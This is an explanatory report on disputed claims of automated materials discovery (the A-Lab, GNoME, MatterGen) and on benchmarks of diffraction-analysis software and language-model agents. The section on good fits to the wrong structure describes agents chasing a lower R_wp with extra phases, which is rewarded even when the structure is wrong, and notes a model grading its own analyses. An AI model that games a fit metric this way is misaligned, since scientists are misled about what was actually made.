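Leeman and colleagues report that the group of Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, conceded that the system fell short of human standards. The group maintained that the A-Lab offers "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made", after which chemists can improve the synthesis and study the product. The group also said that the compounds were new to the A-Lab because they were not in its training data.

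The critics rejected both points. They argued that the patterns did not prove that the new materials could be made, and that the title and abstract were highly misleading if "novel" only meant absent from the training data.

Much of this depends on what counts as the substance. If it is a given composition in a given framework, ordered or not, the defence is reasonable for most of the 13 compounds whose only listed problem is ordering. It does not work for samples whose strongest peaks the target cannot explain. There is still a case for using such a laboratory as a first screen, with chemists checking whatever it flags, but its results must then be described as screening results, and the 2023 paper presented them as discoveries.

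### The correction of January 2026

*Nature* published the correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. It changed the end of the title from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials". The main changes to the results are as follows.

| | As published in 2023 | As corrected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Successes | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
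| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports | None known for 52 of the 58 targets | Same or closely related compositions reported for many targets |

The A-Lab team removed one of the 41 successes because they found the compound in the training data. They refined the diffraction patterns of the remaining 40 by hand and confirmed 36. They judged the other four inconclusive because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases. Comparing the two lists of targets shows that the removed compound was Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈. Leeman and colleagues had pointed out that chemists reported this exact composition in 1970.

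The correction removed only that compound because of how the paper now uses "novel". Many of the remaining targets also have earlier reports, but they stayed because the recipe software had not learned from those reports. Both versions of the paper call the targets "new to the lab" in this sense. But the 2023 version also said that 52 of the targets had no previous synthesis reports, and it described the candidates that passed its literature search as previously unsynthesized. Readers in 2023 therefore had good reason to think the paper was claiming compounds new to science.

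The correction also made smaller wording changes. The A-Lab's "materials-discovery platform" became a "materials-synthesis platform", and its rate went from more than two "new materials" a day to two "additional materials" a day. The summary beneath the abstract, at least in the copy on PubMed Central, still states that the A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

The manual check is better evidence than the original automated one because Szymanski and colleagues compared each target with known phases. However, they were checking their own claim, and they used the original diffraction patterns, so they could not recover information missing from those patterns. They also note that a confirmed target may be impure and that many of the samples contain prominent byproducts.

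The corrected count and the critique by Leeman and colleagues each list 36 compounds, but the lists differ. Leeman and colleagues counted the samples classed as full successes, including two that the researchers finished by hand, and left out the seven partial successes. The corrected count excludes those two and the removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, but includes partial successes. The lists share between 29 and 33 compounds, depending on which four the researchers judged inconclusive, so the correction does not clear all 36 compounds that the critics disputed.

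### What the dispute settled

In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that a laboratory run by software can do: carry out the intended experiment, learn enough from the result to choose the next one, and leave a record that supports a scientific claim. Roughly speaking, the A-Lab did well on the first and badly on the third.

Nobody in this dispute denied that the robots ran the syntheses. Leeman and colleagues call it impressive that robots took over the labour-intensive steps and completed a full cycle of synthesis and measurement. Szymanski and colleagues report that, over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations had faults and about 0.5% of samples were lost to broken crucibles. Those figures cover a much longer period than the 17 days, but they are consistent with the machinery having worked.

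Both sides now agree that the automated interpretation was not good enough to identify the phases, but they still disagree about what the phases are. The authors say that 36 patterns cannot be fitted satisfactorily without the target, while the critics had offered known phases as likely explanations for nearly all of those they examined. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the authors count a disordered version of a target as the target. Where the critics name the known disordered compound as the product, both sides may be describing the same powder.

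Ordering remains unproven for most of the compounds where it matters, and is very unlikely for a few, such as Mg₃NiO₄. The correction does not claim to have shown ordering, and the study's standard for success does not require it.

The critics were largely right about novelty. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a related composition for 44 of the 57 targets, and states that none were found for the other 13.

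| Earlier report of the same or a related composition | Reported as made, or inconclusive | Not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 38 | 6 |
| None found | 4 | 9 |

(The middle column includes the two compounds finished by hand.) The A-Lab did far better with compositions like those chemists had already made. This is partly expected, since compounds that are easy to make are more likely to have been made before. But it means the 63% success rate is a poor guide to how the laboratory would do in unexplored chemistry, where it obtained at most 4 of 13.

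Those four are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, and Leeman and colleagues dispute them all. Evidence for calcium is missing in the first, and they consider the fits for the other three too poor to count as evidence. If the A-Lab did make something new to science in those 17 days, it is most likely one of these four, but confirming any of them would require a purer sample and an independent measurement.

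However, an earlier report of a compound isn't necessarily correct. According to the supplement, the 1996 report of barium zirconium tin oxide includes no diffraction pattern, and the 1990 report of MgCuP₂O₇ includes neither a pattern nor refinement results. These papers, which establish priority, give readers much less to check than the A-Lab team did. The team published its patterns and structure files, which allowed others to find the faults in them.

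Databases also lag behind the literature. A 2007 paper described MnAgO₂, but its structure reached the ICSD only in 2021. Mineralogists described CaFe₂P₂O₉ as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper that appeared too late for the A-Lab team to find before submitting its own. The compound is not strictly new, but it is the best evidence in the set that the predictions can be right.

### GNoME: a dispute over predictions

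The A-Lab checked its targets against predictions from GNoME, a machine-learning system built at Google DeepMind. GNoME predicted about 2.2 million crystal structures. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) presents roughly 380,000 of them as the most stable and reports that other laboratories had independently made 736 of these.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found little evidence of any compound that was novel, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out most practical uses. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", because the word suggests a use and the work had only predicted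 compounds. But they thought the compositions generally credible and the underlying approach sound, and they expected the list to contain some striking compounds they had not come across.

Leeman and colleagues also looked at a small fraction of the GNoME predictions and noticed that these, like the A-Lab's targets, included ordered versions of compounds that chemists know in disordered form. They point out that the GNoME paper does not mention compositional disorder.

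According to Leeman and colleagues, DeepMind responded that it had used a 2021 copy of the ICSD, and that it counts a prediction as a success when chemists have since made the compound. Leeman and colleagues agree. This is a fair test, because the system could not have copied the answer, but it covers only 736 of the 380,000 compounds on the list, or about 0.2%. Chemists chose to make those compounds for their own reasons, so they probably resemble known compounds more than the rest do.

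This dispute differs from the one over the A-Lab because most GNoME entries have no sample or diffraction pattern to re-analyse. Cheetham and Seshadri used chemical judgement to assess whether the predictions were worth pursuing, and their verdict on usefulness depends on what the list is for. Someone choosing what to synthesize next could remove the radioactive entries with a simple filter. Compounds that would actually be disordered are harder to filter out because the calculations behind the list represent every compound as ordered.

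### MatterGen: was the one synthesized compound already known?

MatterGen, a Microsoft model, generates crystal structures to match a requested property. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) requested a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators synthesized one of the proposed structures, the tantalum-chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals.

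Mikkel Juelsholt, a materials chemist, argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2025) that the compound was not new. In his reading, the product was Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂, a disordered oxide reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

A count of electric charges favours Juelsholt's formula. Tantalum in such oxides normally has a charge of +5, chromium +3 and oxygen −2. One tantalum and one chromium therefore balance four oxygens, which gives the 1972 compound's formula doubled. In TaCr₂O₆, the chromium atoms would need an average charge of +3.5, which is unusual in an oxide made in a furnace. This makes the known compound more plausible but doesn't prove that it was the one made. Elemental analysis of single grains would be a good test, because the known compound has equal numbers of chromium and tantalum atoms, while TaCr₂O₆ has twice as many chromium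 atoms as tantalum.

The MatterGen paper had already acknowledged part of the problem. It reported that tantalum and chromium were mixed in the product, not ordered as predicted, and it introduced an algorithm for recognizing when two ordered structures are versions of the same disordered one. It was more open about ordering than the 2023 A-Lab paper, but it does not answer the charge that the compound was in the training data, which is the reason the A-Lab team withdrew Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈.

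If Juelsholt is right, the measurement of 169 gigapascals still holds for the sample, but the experiment is no longer a useful test of whether the model can design a material outside its training data.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Critics chose these three announcements because they were prominent and made large claims. Nobody has re-analysed a random sample of announced discoveries, so these cases cannot show how often such claims fail across the field. Even for the A-Lab, where the critics discussed every claimed success, the failure rate depends on the standard applied. The critics judged that at least 40 of 43 claims lack adequate support, while the A-Lab team counted 4 of 40 as inconclusive.

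There is also no comparison group. To learn whether automated laboratories make more mistakes than people do, somebody would have to apply the same scrutiny to a similar number of compounds that chemists made and identified by hand. Some of the older reports give thin evidence for their identifications, which suggests that not all of these compounds would pass.

Re-analysis also cannot easily separate the software's errors from those of the people using it. In the eight changed structure files, for example, people substituted a disordered version of the target where they suspected that disorder had caused a bad automatic fit, according to both versions of the paper. The bad fit was a useful warning in those cases, but people then treated the disordered structure as a success without establishing whether it was already known. People also wrote the claim of 52 unreported targets, after a literature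 search that missed most of the earlier reports now in the supplement.

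## How automated analysis scores against experts in controlled tests

In a controlled test, software analyses patterns whose answers are already known, so testers can measure its error rate, which re-analysing prominent announcements cannot establish. But these tests provide little evidence of how software compares with human experts. The most direct comparison, in *Dara*, involved 20 patterns and one expert, who could consult the software's suggestions. The other recent tests compare software only with reference answers.

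### How Dara searches for phases

Dara, from Ceder's group at the A-Lab, searches for every combination of known phases that could explain a powder pattern and leaves fine details such as atomic positions to experts.

The user supplies the pattern and the elements that may be in the sample. Dara collects the reference structures that contain only those elements and removes organic compounds and duplicates. It also discards any phase whose calculated energy is more than 100 meV per atom above the most stable alternative, but keeps phases that have no calculated energy.

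Dara then compares each structure's calculated peaks with the measured ones. Some peaks match. Some are in the right place but differ in height by more than a factor of five. Others appear only in the measurement ("missing" from the reference) or only in the calculation ("extra"). The score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{I_{\text{matched}} + I_{\text{wrong height}} - 0.1\,I_{\text{missing}} - 0.5\,I_{\text{extra}}}{I_{\text{measured}}}$$

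where each I is the total intensity of the peaks of that kind. The penalty for missing peaks is light because another phase may explain them. Extra peaks are harder to excuse, since they often mean that the atoms are ordered differently from the reference. Peaks of the wrong height count fully in a phase's favour, so this step cannot detect ordering that changes only the heights.

Structures that score well enter a search tree. Dara starts each branch with one phase and adds others one at a time, from the strongest peaks to the weakest, so that it never tries the same combination twice. It runs a Rietveld refinement on each combination, letting the cell dimensions change by at most 1%, compared with 10% in the A-Lab's original refinement program. A branch continues only if the new phase improves the fit by at least 2%. Dara measures this with R_pb, a residual that leaves out the fitted background,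 because a high, smooth background is easy to fit and makes R_wp look better than it should. The default limit is five phases, since the peaks of larger mixtures usually overlap too much to separate.

Many candidates have nearly identical patterns. Dara groups these and continues with one representative, the candidate with the highest figure of merit:

$$\text{FoM} = \frac{1}{(1-\rho) + \Delta U}, \qquad \Delta U = 100\left(\frac{|a-a_0|}{a_0} + \frac{|b-b_0|}{b_0} + \frac{|c-c_0|}{c_0}\right)$$

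Here ρ measures how well the calculated and measured patterns agree, with the effect of the background removed, so 1−ρ measures the misfit. ΔU adds up the percentage changes that the refinement made to the three cell lengths, from the reference values a₀, b₀ and c₀ to a, b and c.

Suppose a powder contains a manganese-chromium oxide and some unreacted Cr₂O₃. The database has two such oxides with almost the same diffraction pattern, MnCr₂O₄ (cubic cell length 8.435 Å) and CrMn₁.₅O₄ (8.479 Å). The refined cell length is 8.454 Å. These lengths come from a real sample that Dara analysed, but the mixture and the misfits are invented, and 1−ρ is taken as a percentage.

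| Candidate | 1−ρ | ΔU | FoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MnCr₂O₄ | 4.0 | 3 × 0.225 = 0.68 | 0.214 |
| CrMn₁.₅O₄ | 3.9 | 3 × 0.295 = 0.88 | 0.209 |

CrMn₁.₅O₄ fits slightly better, but Dara chooses MnCr₂O₄ as the representative because its unit cell had to change less. Dara then adds Cr₂O₃, and R_pb drops from 25% to 9%. A third phase would lower it only to 8.9%, so Dara stops extending that branch. The report to the user lists Cr₂O₃ and both versions of the oxide.

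The developers suggested that the real sample's intermediate cell length might mean it contained equal amounts of manganese and chromium, as the starting mixture did. Linear interpolation gives about 45% manganese, which agrees only roughly, and elemental analysis would be a better test.

When the search ends, Dara returns all the combinations in the best-fitting cluster. For one sample made from six elements, it returned four combinations, with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four contain the same two main phases. The third phase could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, a cobalt aluminate, or a sodium cobalt oxide, and the main evidence for any of them is a single peak near 36.5°. A program that returned only the combination with the lowest R_wp would have chosen one of these four based on a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point.

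### Dara against Jade and one expert

Dara's developers compared it with Jade, a widely used commercial program, on two sets of samples. For the first set, they made 20 mixtures, each from two or three of ten commercial powders, and scanned every mixture for two minutes and again for eight. For the second, they heated 20 pairs of ingredients in the A-Lab, often at temperatures too low for the reaction to finish, which produced realistic mixtures of products and leftover ingredients.

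| Patterns | What counts as a success | Dara | Jade | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 powder mixtures, 2-minute scans | Every ingredient found and no false phases | 18 | 16 | Did not take part |
| 20 powder mixtures, 8-minute scans | Every ingredient found and no false phases | 20 | 18 | Did not take part |
| 20 reaction products | Every peak explained | 15 | 7 | 16 |

The powder mixtures are the cleaner test because the developers had weighed the ingredients and knew what each mixture contained. They made one exception, for a bismuth carbonate at about 3% that both programs detected and that may have formed during mixing. Every ingredient made up at least 10% of its mixture, so the test shows little about trace impurities. The ingredients are also well-studied compounds with good reference structures.

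Nobody knew for certain which phases the reaction products contained, so the developers counted the patterns in which an analysis explained every peak, a weaker standard than correctness. All four answers for the six-element sample might meet it, though at most one is right. Dara and the expert failed on the same four patterns, possibly because the databases lacked some phases. Dara failed on one more because it chose the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide. The right form has a peak near 20°, but so does YFeO₃, the main phase, so the peak matcher treated that peak as already explained.

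*Dara* concludes that the program can match a human's performance, a stronger claim than scores of 15 and 16 can support. With only one expert, the test can't show how much experts differ. The expert also used Dara's suggestions, which makes the two scores less independent and may have raised the expert's. Jade ran without supervision, so its 7 out of 20 doesn't show how well a crystallographer could do with it. A fair comparison would need several experts working without Dara's output on samples already identified by an independent measurement.

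The evidence for Dara's speed is stronger. Dara is slower than Jade, which takes seconds, because it runs hundreds of refinements per pattern, but it analyzed 14 of the 20 reaction products in under two minutes each. Two took more than eight minutes, and searches with many reference structures can take hours. The developers did not report how long the expert took.

The Dara paper also reports that the software could not identify a well-studied family of disordered lithium-manganese-titanium oxides, because the ICSD had no reference structure for them. Dara also sometimes proposes lithium or sodium metal in powders measured in ordinary air, where those metals would react. These metals have only a few strong peaks, which are easy to match by accident. A chemist would dismiss the suggestion at once, and a fairly simple rule could filter it out.

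### Agents on simulated and measured patterns

Identifying phases from a list is easier than working out an unlisted structure. In the next tests, language-model agents attempted both.

*Verifiable pXRD* introduces pXRD-Bench, a set of 200 simulated patterns, each from a single phase. The agent receives the composition, the X-ray wavelength and the pattern, and must return a complete crystal structure. Half the answers are ordered structures from the Materials Project that several specialist programs had seen in training. The other half are computer-generated structures with no match in an index of about 3.3 million public records. The researchers gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, progressively more help.

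| Help given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Familiar structures (of 100) | New structures (of 100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 | 27% |
| Programming tools and a structure database | 60 | 44 | 52% |
| Crystallography software as well | 58 | 56 | 57% |
| A 139-word guide and a software adapter as well | 77 | 61 | 69% |

The best specialist programs got 30.5% to 32% right on their first attempt, and two of the three had a hint about the number of atoms in the repeating unit.

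The guide mostly explains which files count and what form an answer must take, and the researchers credit much of the gain in the table's last step to this closer match with the scoring. One of its instructions is to submit separate ordered structures instead of a structure with mixed sites. That suits this benchmark, but many of the A-Lab's disputed products were probably disordered, and an agent following this instruction would start from the wrong assumption that they were ordered.

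In *AutoXRD*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Wu and Sun (2027) tested ten language models on a wider range of tasks. Each model attempted 134. One hundred require a judgement or a calculation, such as deciding whether to accept a fit, and 70 of those use generated data. The other 34 are complete analyses of measured patterns, 30 from X-rays and four from neutrons. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine several criteria, so they are not percentages of correct answers.

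The models averaged 61.9 on the questions and 53.7 on the complete analyses. GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, with 81.1. The models were much better at reviewing analyses than at doing them. They scored 88.0 when judging the history of a finished refinement, but only 44.0 when deciding whether a proposed refinement step was allowed and 33.0 when estimating how much of each phase a sample contained. They also did badly at indexing, which means working out the size and shape of the repeating unit from the peak positions. Nine in ten indexing runs passed the checks on execution and physical plausibility, so a laboratory that checked only for crashes and missing files would have accepted most of them, but their numerical accuracy averaged only 26.9.

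This test did not compare the models with humans either. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the scientific quality of the complete analyses, including its own, and that grade makes up 30% of the score. Its lead over the other OpenAI models might therefore partly reflect its own grading preferences, although most of the score comes from numerical measures.

### Why simulated patterns are easier

The simulated patterns in pXRD-Bench include random noise but few other imperfections of real measurements. They all use a single wavelength and the same peak shape, and they have no background. The simulation assumes that the grains are randomly oriented and that the powder sits at exactly the right height. Each pattern comes from a single phase, and the agent is given its composition.

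Real samples don't meet most of these conditions. A copper X-ray tube usually emits two closely spaced wavelengths. Flat or needle-shaped grains tend to line up when someone presses the powder into a holder, which strengthens some peaks and weakens others. If the powder sits slightly too high or low, the peaks shift. Strain and small grains broaden the peaks, and leftover ingredients add extra ones. Each of these effects can look like a change in structure, so the software has to distinguish them from actual structural changes.

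The neural network CPICANN identified single phases with 98.5% accuracy on simulated patterns but only 80% on measured ones, according to the survey of earlier work in *Dara*. Mixtures are even harder to analyze. *XDecomposer* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns to split a mixed pattern into its components, but still describes multiphase analysis as a fundamental bottleneck.

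*Verifiable pXRD* tried to prepare an agent for real mixtures by having it practise on more realistic simulations, with backgrounds, strain and several phases. A second copy of the model, which could see the answers, studied the failures and wrote advice and a small search tool. The paper then tested the agent on 15 measured patterns from reactions of tungsten oxide with compounds of ten other metals.

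The average R_wp fell from 7.90% to 6.71% with the advice. But an agent that had no advice and could read the simulator's code and the description of the samples did better, at 5.98%. Giving that agent the advice worsened its result to 6.49%. The advised agents tended to choose simple backgrounds, which the researchers suspect they learned from the limited range of backgrounds in the simulator.

### Good fits to the wrong structure

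The checking software (the "verifier") can compare an answer with the correct one only when the correct one is known. In pXRD-Bench, a program compares the submitted structure with the hidden one, allowing moderate errors in cell size and atomic positions. For a measured pattern with no known answer, the verifier can only reopen the agent's saved refinement and recalculate the fit error, R_wp. This confirms that the agent reported the error accurately but gives no independent evidence that the phases are right.

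In 2024 MIT News reported on Crystalyze, a program that generates possible structures and compares their simulated patterns with the measured one. One of its developers said that if the two look exactly alike, "then we know we got it right". That check fails for materials like the A-Lab's tin pyrochlore. Crystalyze was right about 67% of the time in its developers' tests, but in pXRD-Bench it recovered 13 of 200 structures on its first attempt. The tests used different samples and probably different standards, so the gap doesn't show that either team made a mistake, but it does show that an accuracy figure means little without knowing how it was measured.

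The more structures, extra phases and background terms an agent tries in search of the lowest R_wp, the more likely it is to find a wrong model with a lower R_wp than the right one. If the agent's reward is based on R_wp, it then has no incentive to choose the right model.

An earlier human-approved analysis had found Sr₂WO₅, at about 25% by weight, in the strontium sample among the 15 measured patterns, but the agents' reference library lacked that structure. The agent with access to the simulator's code had the best average fit over all 15 samples, yet it missed Sr₂WO₅ in all nine of its attempts on the strontium sample. In one attempt it lowered R_wp to 8.98% by using eight phases. The agent with the practice-derived advice found Sr₂WO₅ in three of nine attempts by taking a related barium-rhenium compound from the library and substituting strontium and tungsten. In one of these it reached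 an R_wp of 7.12% with only three phases. This model was the better explanation and also fit better, but the other agent did not find it by improving the model it already had.

Refinement can even reduce the number of correct answers. When the researchers refined structures from a program called PXRDGen, the typical misfit on the 100 familiar problems fell from about 94% to 52%, but the number of correct first answers also fell, from 47 to 32. A laboratory tracking only the misfit would have recorded an improvement. Problems with the refinement and export software may account for some of the drop in correct answers.

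On easier problems, a low R_wp can be a good guide to the right structure. The researchers ran an agent eight times on each of 20 simulated patterns and kept the structure with the lowest R_wp. In 18 cases, at least one run found the right structure, and it always had the lowest R_wp. In the other two, no run found it, so picking the lowest R_wp would have returned a wrong structure.

Wu and Sun found the same weakness in how models judge fits. In one task, nine of the ten models accepted a new fit that had a lower R_wp but failed to explain a peak that the old fit had explained. Wu and Sun's remedy is to have fixed rules make the decision instead of the language model. Before each structured refinement step, the agent must predict which features of the misfit will change and by how much. The rules reject the step if the prediction fails, if the share of unexplained peaks rises by more than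 0.02, or if the new model breaks a physical limit, such as a site holding more than one atom on average.

Removing the acceptance checks lowered one model's score on the relevant questions from 90.0 to 72.5. Some of this effect may be circular, because those questions ask whether a result passes validation, and the checks do a similar validation. Still, a rule about unexplained peaks is easy to apply and can be automated.

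### Sending only the doubtful cases to an expert

Software that makes some errors can still save expert work if it flags its doubtful answers. An analyser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. A laboratory can then accept the confident answers and refer the rest to experts.

An analyser's ability to flag its own errors can matter more than its overall accuracy. In an invented example, two analysers each process 200 patterns and flag 60 for an expert, who corrects every error among them. Analyser A is right 80% of the time and flags 35 of its 40 errors, leaving 5 uncorrected. Analyser B is right 90% of the time, but its flags are no better than chance, so they include only 6 of its 20 errors and 14 remain.

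| | Errors at the start | Errors the expert corrects | Errors among the 140 accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser A | 40 | 35 | 5 (3.6%) |
| Analyser B | 20 | 6 | 14 (10%) |

The expert works 30 hours in both cases, instead of 100 for a full review, and the less accurate analyser leaves the better record.

*Verifiable pXRD* reports a test in which a language model reviewed 200 attempts by the study's best agent without seeing the correct structures. The model either accepted each answer or called for another try. The researchers tuned its instructions on separate problems and compared it with a simple R_wp cutoff. In 59 of the 200 attempts, none of the submitted structures was correct.

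| Reviewer | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, first instructions | 69 | 1 | 131 |
| Language model, tuned instructions | 110 | 7 | 90 |
| R_wp of 6.66% or less | 104 | 7 | 96 |

If the 90 answers sent back had gone to an expert, the expert's caseload would have fallen by 55%, and the error rate among accepted answers would have been about 6%, compared with almost 30% without review. The first instructions were much safer but saved far less work. The better choice depends on how serious an error would be, and people have to judge that.

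The language model did only slightly better than the R_wp cutoff, which missed the same number of errors but sent back six more answers. The researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results, so it would probably do worse on new data. The test also used simulated single phases, where R_wp is most informative. Nobody has published similar figures for the measured mixtures in either study, and the 15 tungsten samples couldn't provide them because their true compositions are uncertain.

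Dara offers a different kind of flag, because it can return several good answers for one pattern, and such a pattern is an obvious candidate for referral. But the number of answers also depends on how thoroughly chemists have studied the elements involved. Sodium aluminium silicates have many recorded variants, so Dara tends to return many alternatives for them. In a little-studied system it may find only one, which could look certain merely because the database is sparse. Gregoire, Gomes and colleagues use a more formal method, a program called CrystalShift that estimates a probability for each combination of phases. Those probabilities only compare the candidates with each other, so a wrong combination can still get a high probability if the true phase is not on the list.

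A laboratory would also have to check some of the answers it accepts to learn how many errors get through. This is slow when errors are rare. Analyser A left five errors among 140 accepted answers, and an expert who checked 14 of those answers at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one error. Samples that diffraction cannot settle should go to a second instrument before the expert.

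### Unknown phases and later experiments

A self-driving laboratory that searches for new materials will eventually make a phase that no database contains. The new structures in pXRD-Bench come closest to testing whether an agent can work out the structure of such a phase. The best agent recovered 40 of the 50 structures with a new composition on a known framework of atoms, but only 21 of the 50 with a new framework. The conditions were favourable, because each pattern came from one pure phase of known composition. The structures are also computer-generated, and many may be impossible to make.

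The strontium sample was a real mixture, but other chemists had already described the phase missing from the agents' library, so the researchers could recognize a correct answer. To test software on a new phase, someone would first have to establish its structure by other means, such as single-crystal diffraction, and then withhold the result from the software. Neither Dara's tests nor the agent studies include such a case, so they cannot show how often software would misidentify a new compound as a slightly distorted version of a known one, or report a new compound where there is only a known solid solution.

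The tests also assess only the software's answers and count every pattern equally, so they do not measure how much a wrong label would misdirect later experiments in a working loop. Researchers could measure this without new experiments by replaying a finished campaign with deliberately wrong labels and counting how often the software's choice of next experiment changes.

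## What working autonomous laboratories can make and what they leave to people

Tests on stored patterns leave out most of a laboratory's work. A person or machine also has to weigh powders, clean crucibles and get a melted product out of its container. Accounts of working laboratories cover these tasks, but they are usually written by the people who built the laboratory, who choose projects that suit their robots and have little reason to publish the ones that failed. Such accounts are good evidence that a machine can do a task at least once, but weak evidence of how often it fails or how well it would work with different chemistry.

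Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting one to a new experiment takes extensive manual engineering. They propose software that starts from a scientific goal, designs and simulates a laboratory layout, and builds the robot skills and workflows the laboratory needs. They showed it working on several robots and set-ups, but they tested it end to end on a synthesis of quantum dots (semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across), which other groups had already automated.

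### Liquids are easier to automate than powders

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, makes nanocrystals by pumping measured amounts of liquid through a heated tube and past a detector. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, researchers choose the precursors and set the objective, in this case the brightest light emission from sheet-like nanocrystals free of lead and other heavy metals. The lab tests each recipe in a tiny flowing droplet. Instruments measure the droplet's optical properties, and software adjusts the amounts, temperature and reaction time for the next round. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours.

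Optical measurements suit this search because brightness is the property the researchers wanted. They are less useful for identifying the material, since a bright by-product would score as highly as the intended crystal. There may well be a better material than the one the university calls best in class, because 120 experiments cover a tiny part of the billions of recipes it mentions.

Rainbow, from the same group, relies more on robots. Compound Semiconductor's *Scientists design multi-robot lab to discover new quantum dots* lists a characterisation robot, a pipetting robot and a robotic arm among Rainbow's parts. In AlphaGalileo's *Meet Rainbow*, the group's leader, Milad Abolhasani, says that running reactions in different reactors frees the laboratory from a fixed set of precursors. It can also vary the ligands, the molecules that coat each nanocrystal. This flexibility applies within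 one family of materials, the metal halide perovskite nanocrystals described in the abstract that NC State (2025) reproduces.

MINERVA, at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, makes a wider range of materials. Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025) report in *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* that MINERVA synthesized, purified and measured seven materials from five classes, including metals, metal oxides and metal-organic frameworks. These materials form by different reactions, which makes MINERVA one of the better examples of a general platform. However, chemists generally make such particles in liquid, so the robots can handle them in much the same way.

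Polymer chemists have automated similar work. One group tuned the temperature at which a polymer comes out of solution, in *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers* (2025). Knox, Wu and colleagues pursued several objectives at once in *Self-driving laboratory platform for many-objective self-optimisation of polymer nanoparticle synthesis* (2025). They used "orthogonal" online methods of analysis, which depend on different properties of the sample. These methods are closer to the independent measurement that the A-Lab's powders lacked.

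Thin films take more steps. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* lists the steps used by Ada, an early laboratory that worked on a material for solar cells. Robots mix an ink, spin it into a film, heat the film, photograph it, and measure how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. Software then calculates a "pseudomobility", a stand-in for how easily positive charges move through the film, and picks the next experiment. Somebody has to check that this stand-in tracks the property people care about.

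AutoBot makes and measures halide perovskite films at Berkeley Lab (Nanowerk, 2025). Its preprint, *AI-driven robot enables synthesis-property relation prediction for metal halide perovskites* (2025), notes that the quality of these films is hard to reproduce, particularly in humid air, a difficulty that precise robots don't remove by themselves.

In organic chemistry, a mobile robot at Liverpool moves between a reactor and an instrument that separates a product's components and weighs their molecules. The University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* reports that the platform carries out the reaction, the work-up (the steps that recover the product from the reaction mixture) and the analysis, and that the robot cleans the reactor between runs. Its yields and purity matched those of human chemists. The equipment needs little redesign for the robot, so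 people can use it too. By contrast, Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that in the A-Lab's early days, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that a robot could start it.

Laboratories that work with solid powders need more human help. Fei, Rendy and colleagues built a second A-Lab inside a glovebox (*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, 2026). Robots there do the whole synthesis, but people still handle samples for measurement. The table compares this laboratory with the other kinds.

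| Material | What machines do | What instruments measure | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid powders (Fei and colleagues) | Weigh, mix, heat, grind, put powder on a holder | Diffraction, ionic conductivity | Seal and transfer samples, label vials, clean crucibles, recheck results |
| Liquid-phase nanocrystals (PoLARIS) | Mix, heat and analyse droplets | Optical properties | Choose precursors and objective |
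| Polymer nanoparticles (Knox and colleagues) | Synthesize particles and adjust the recipe | Several independent properties | Set the objectives |
| Thin films (Ada) | Mix ink, coat, heat | Appearance, light absorption, conductance | Choose the material and the stand-in property |
| Organic molecules (Liverpool) | React, work up, clean the reactor | Identity and purity of the product | Choose the reaction and its purpose |

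The short entries in the last column probably understate the work left to people, since there is little reason to mention restocking and maintenance in an abstract or press release. The 2025 review *Materials Discovery in Combinatorial and High-throughput Synthesis and Processing* finds robots useful for repetitive tasks and toxic materials but reports that many complex tasks still depend on people to make decisions, handle materials and adjust the set-up. Another review, *How to accelerate the inorganic materials synthesis*, counts a mix of manual operations and automated workflows as one of three standard designs for an autonomous laboratory, alongside full robot laboratories and microfluidic systems.

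### What the speed figures measure

The Liverpool group estimates from measured timings that its robot could run 12 times as many reactions a week as a human process chemist if it operated several reactors around the clock in an industrial setting. Working all 168 hours of the week would give the robot 4.2 times the hours of a chemist who works 40. The remaining factor of almost three has to come from the extra reactors, which a chemist could also use to some extent.

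Scientific American reports that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher but doesn't explain the comparison. The figure is hard to reconcile with powder synthesis, because a furnace takes just as long to heat and cool whether a robot or a person loads it. Xu and colleagues object to ranking laboratories by any single acceleration factor. They would compare how much evidence each laboratory's records provide for its claims, and they note that a platform following a fixed script can do well on that measure.

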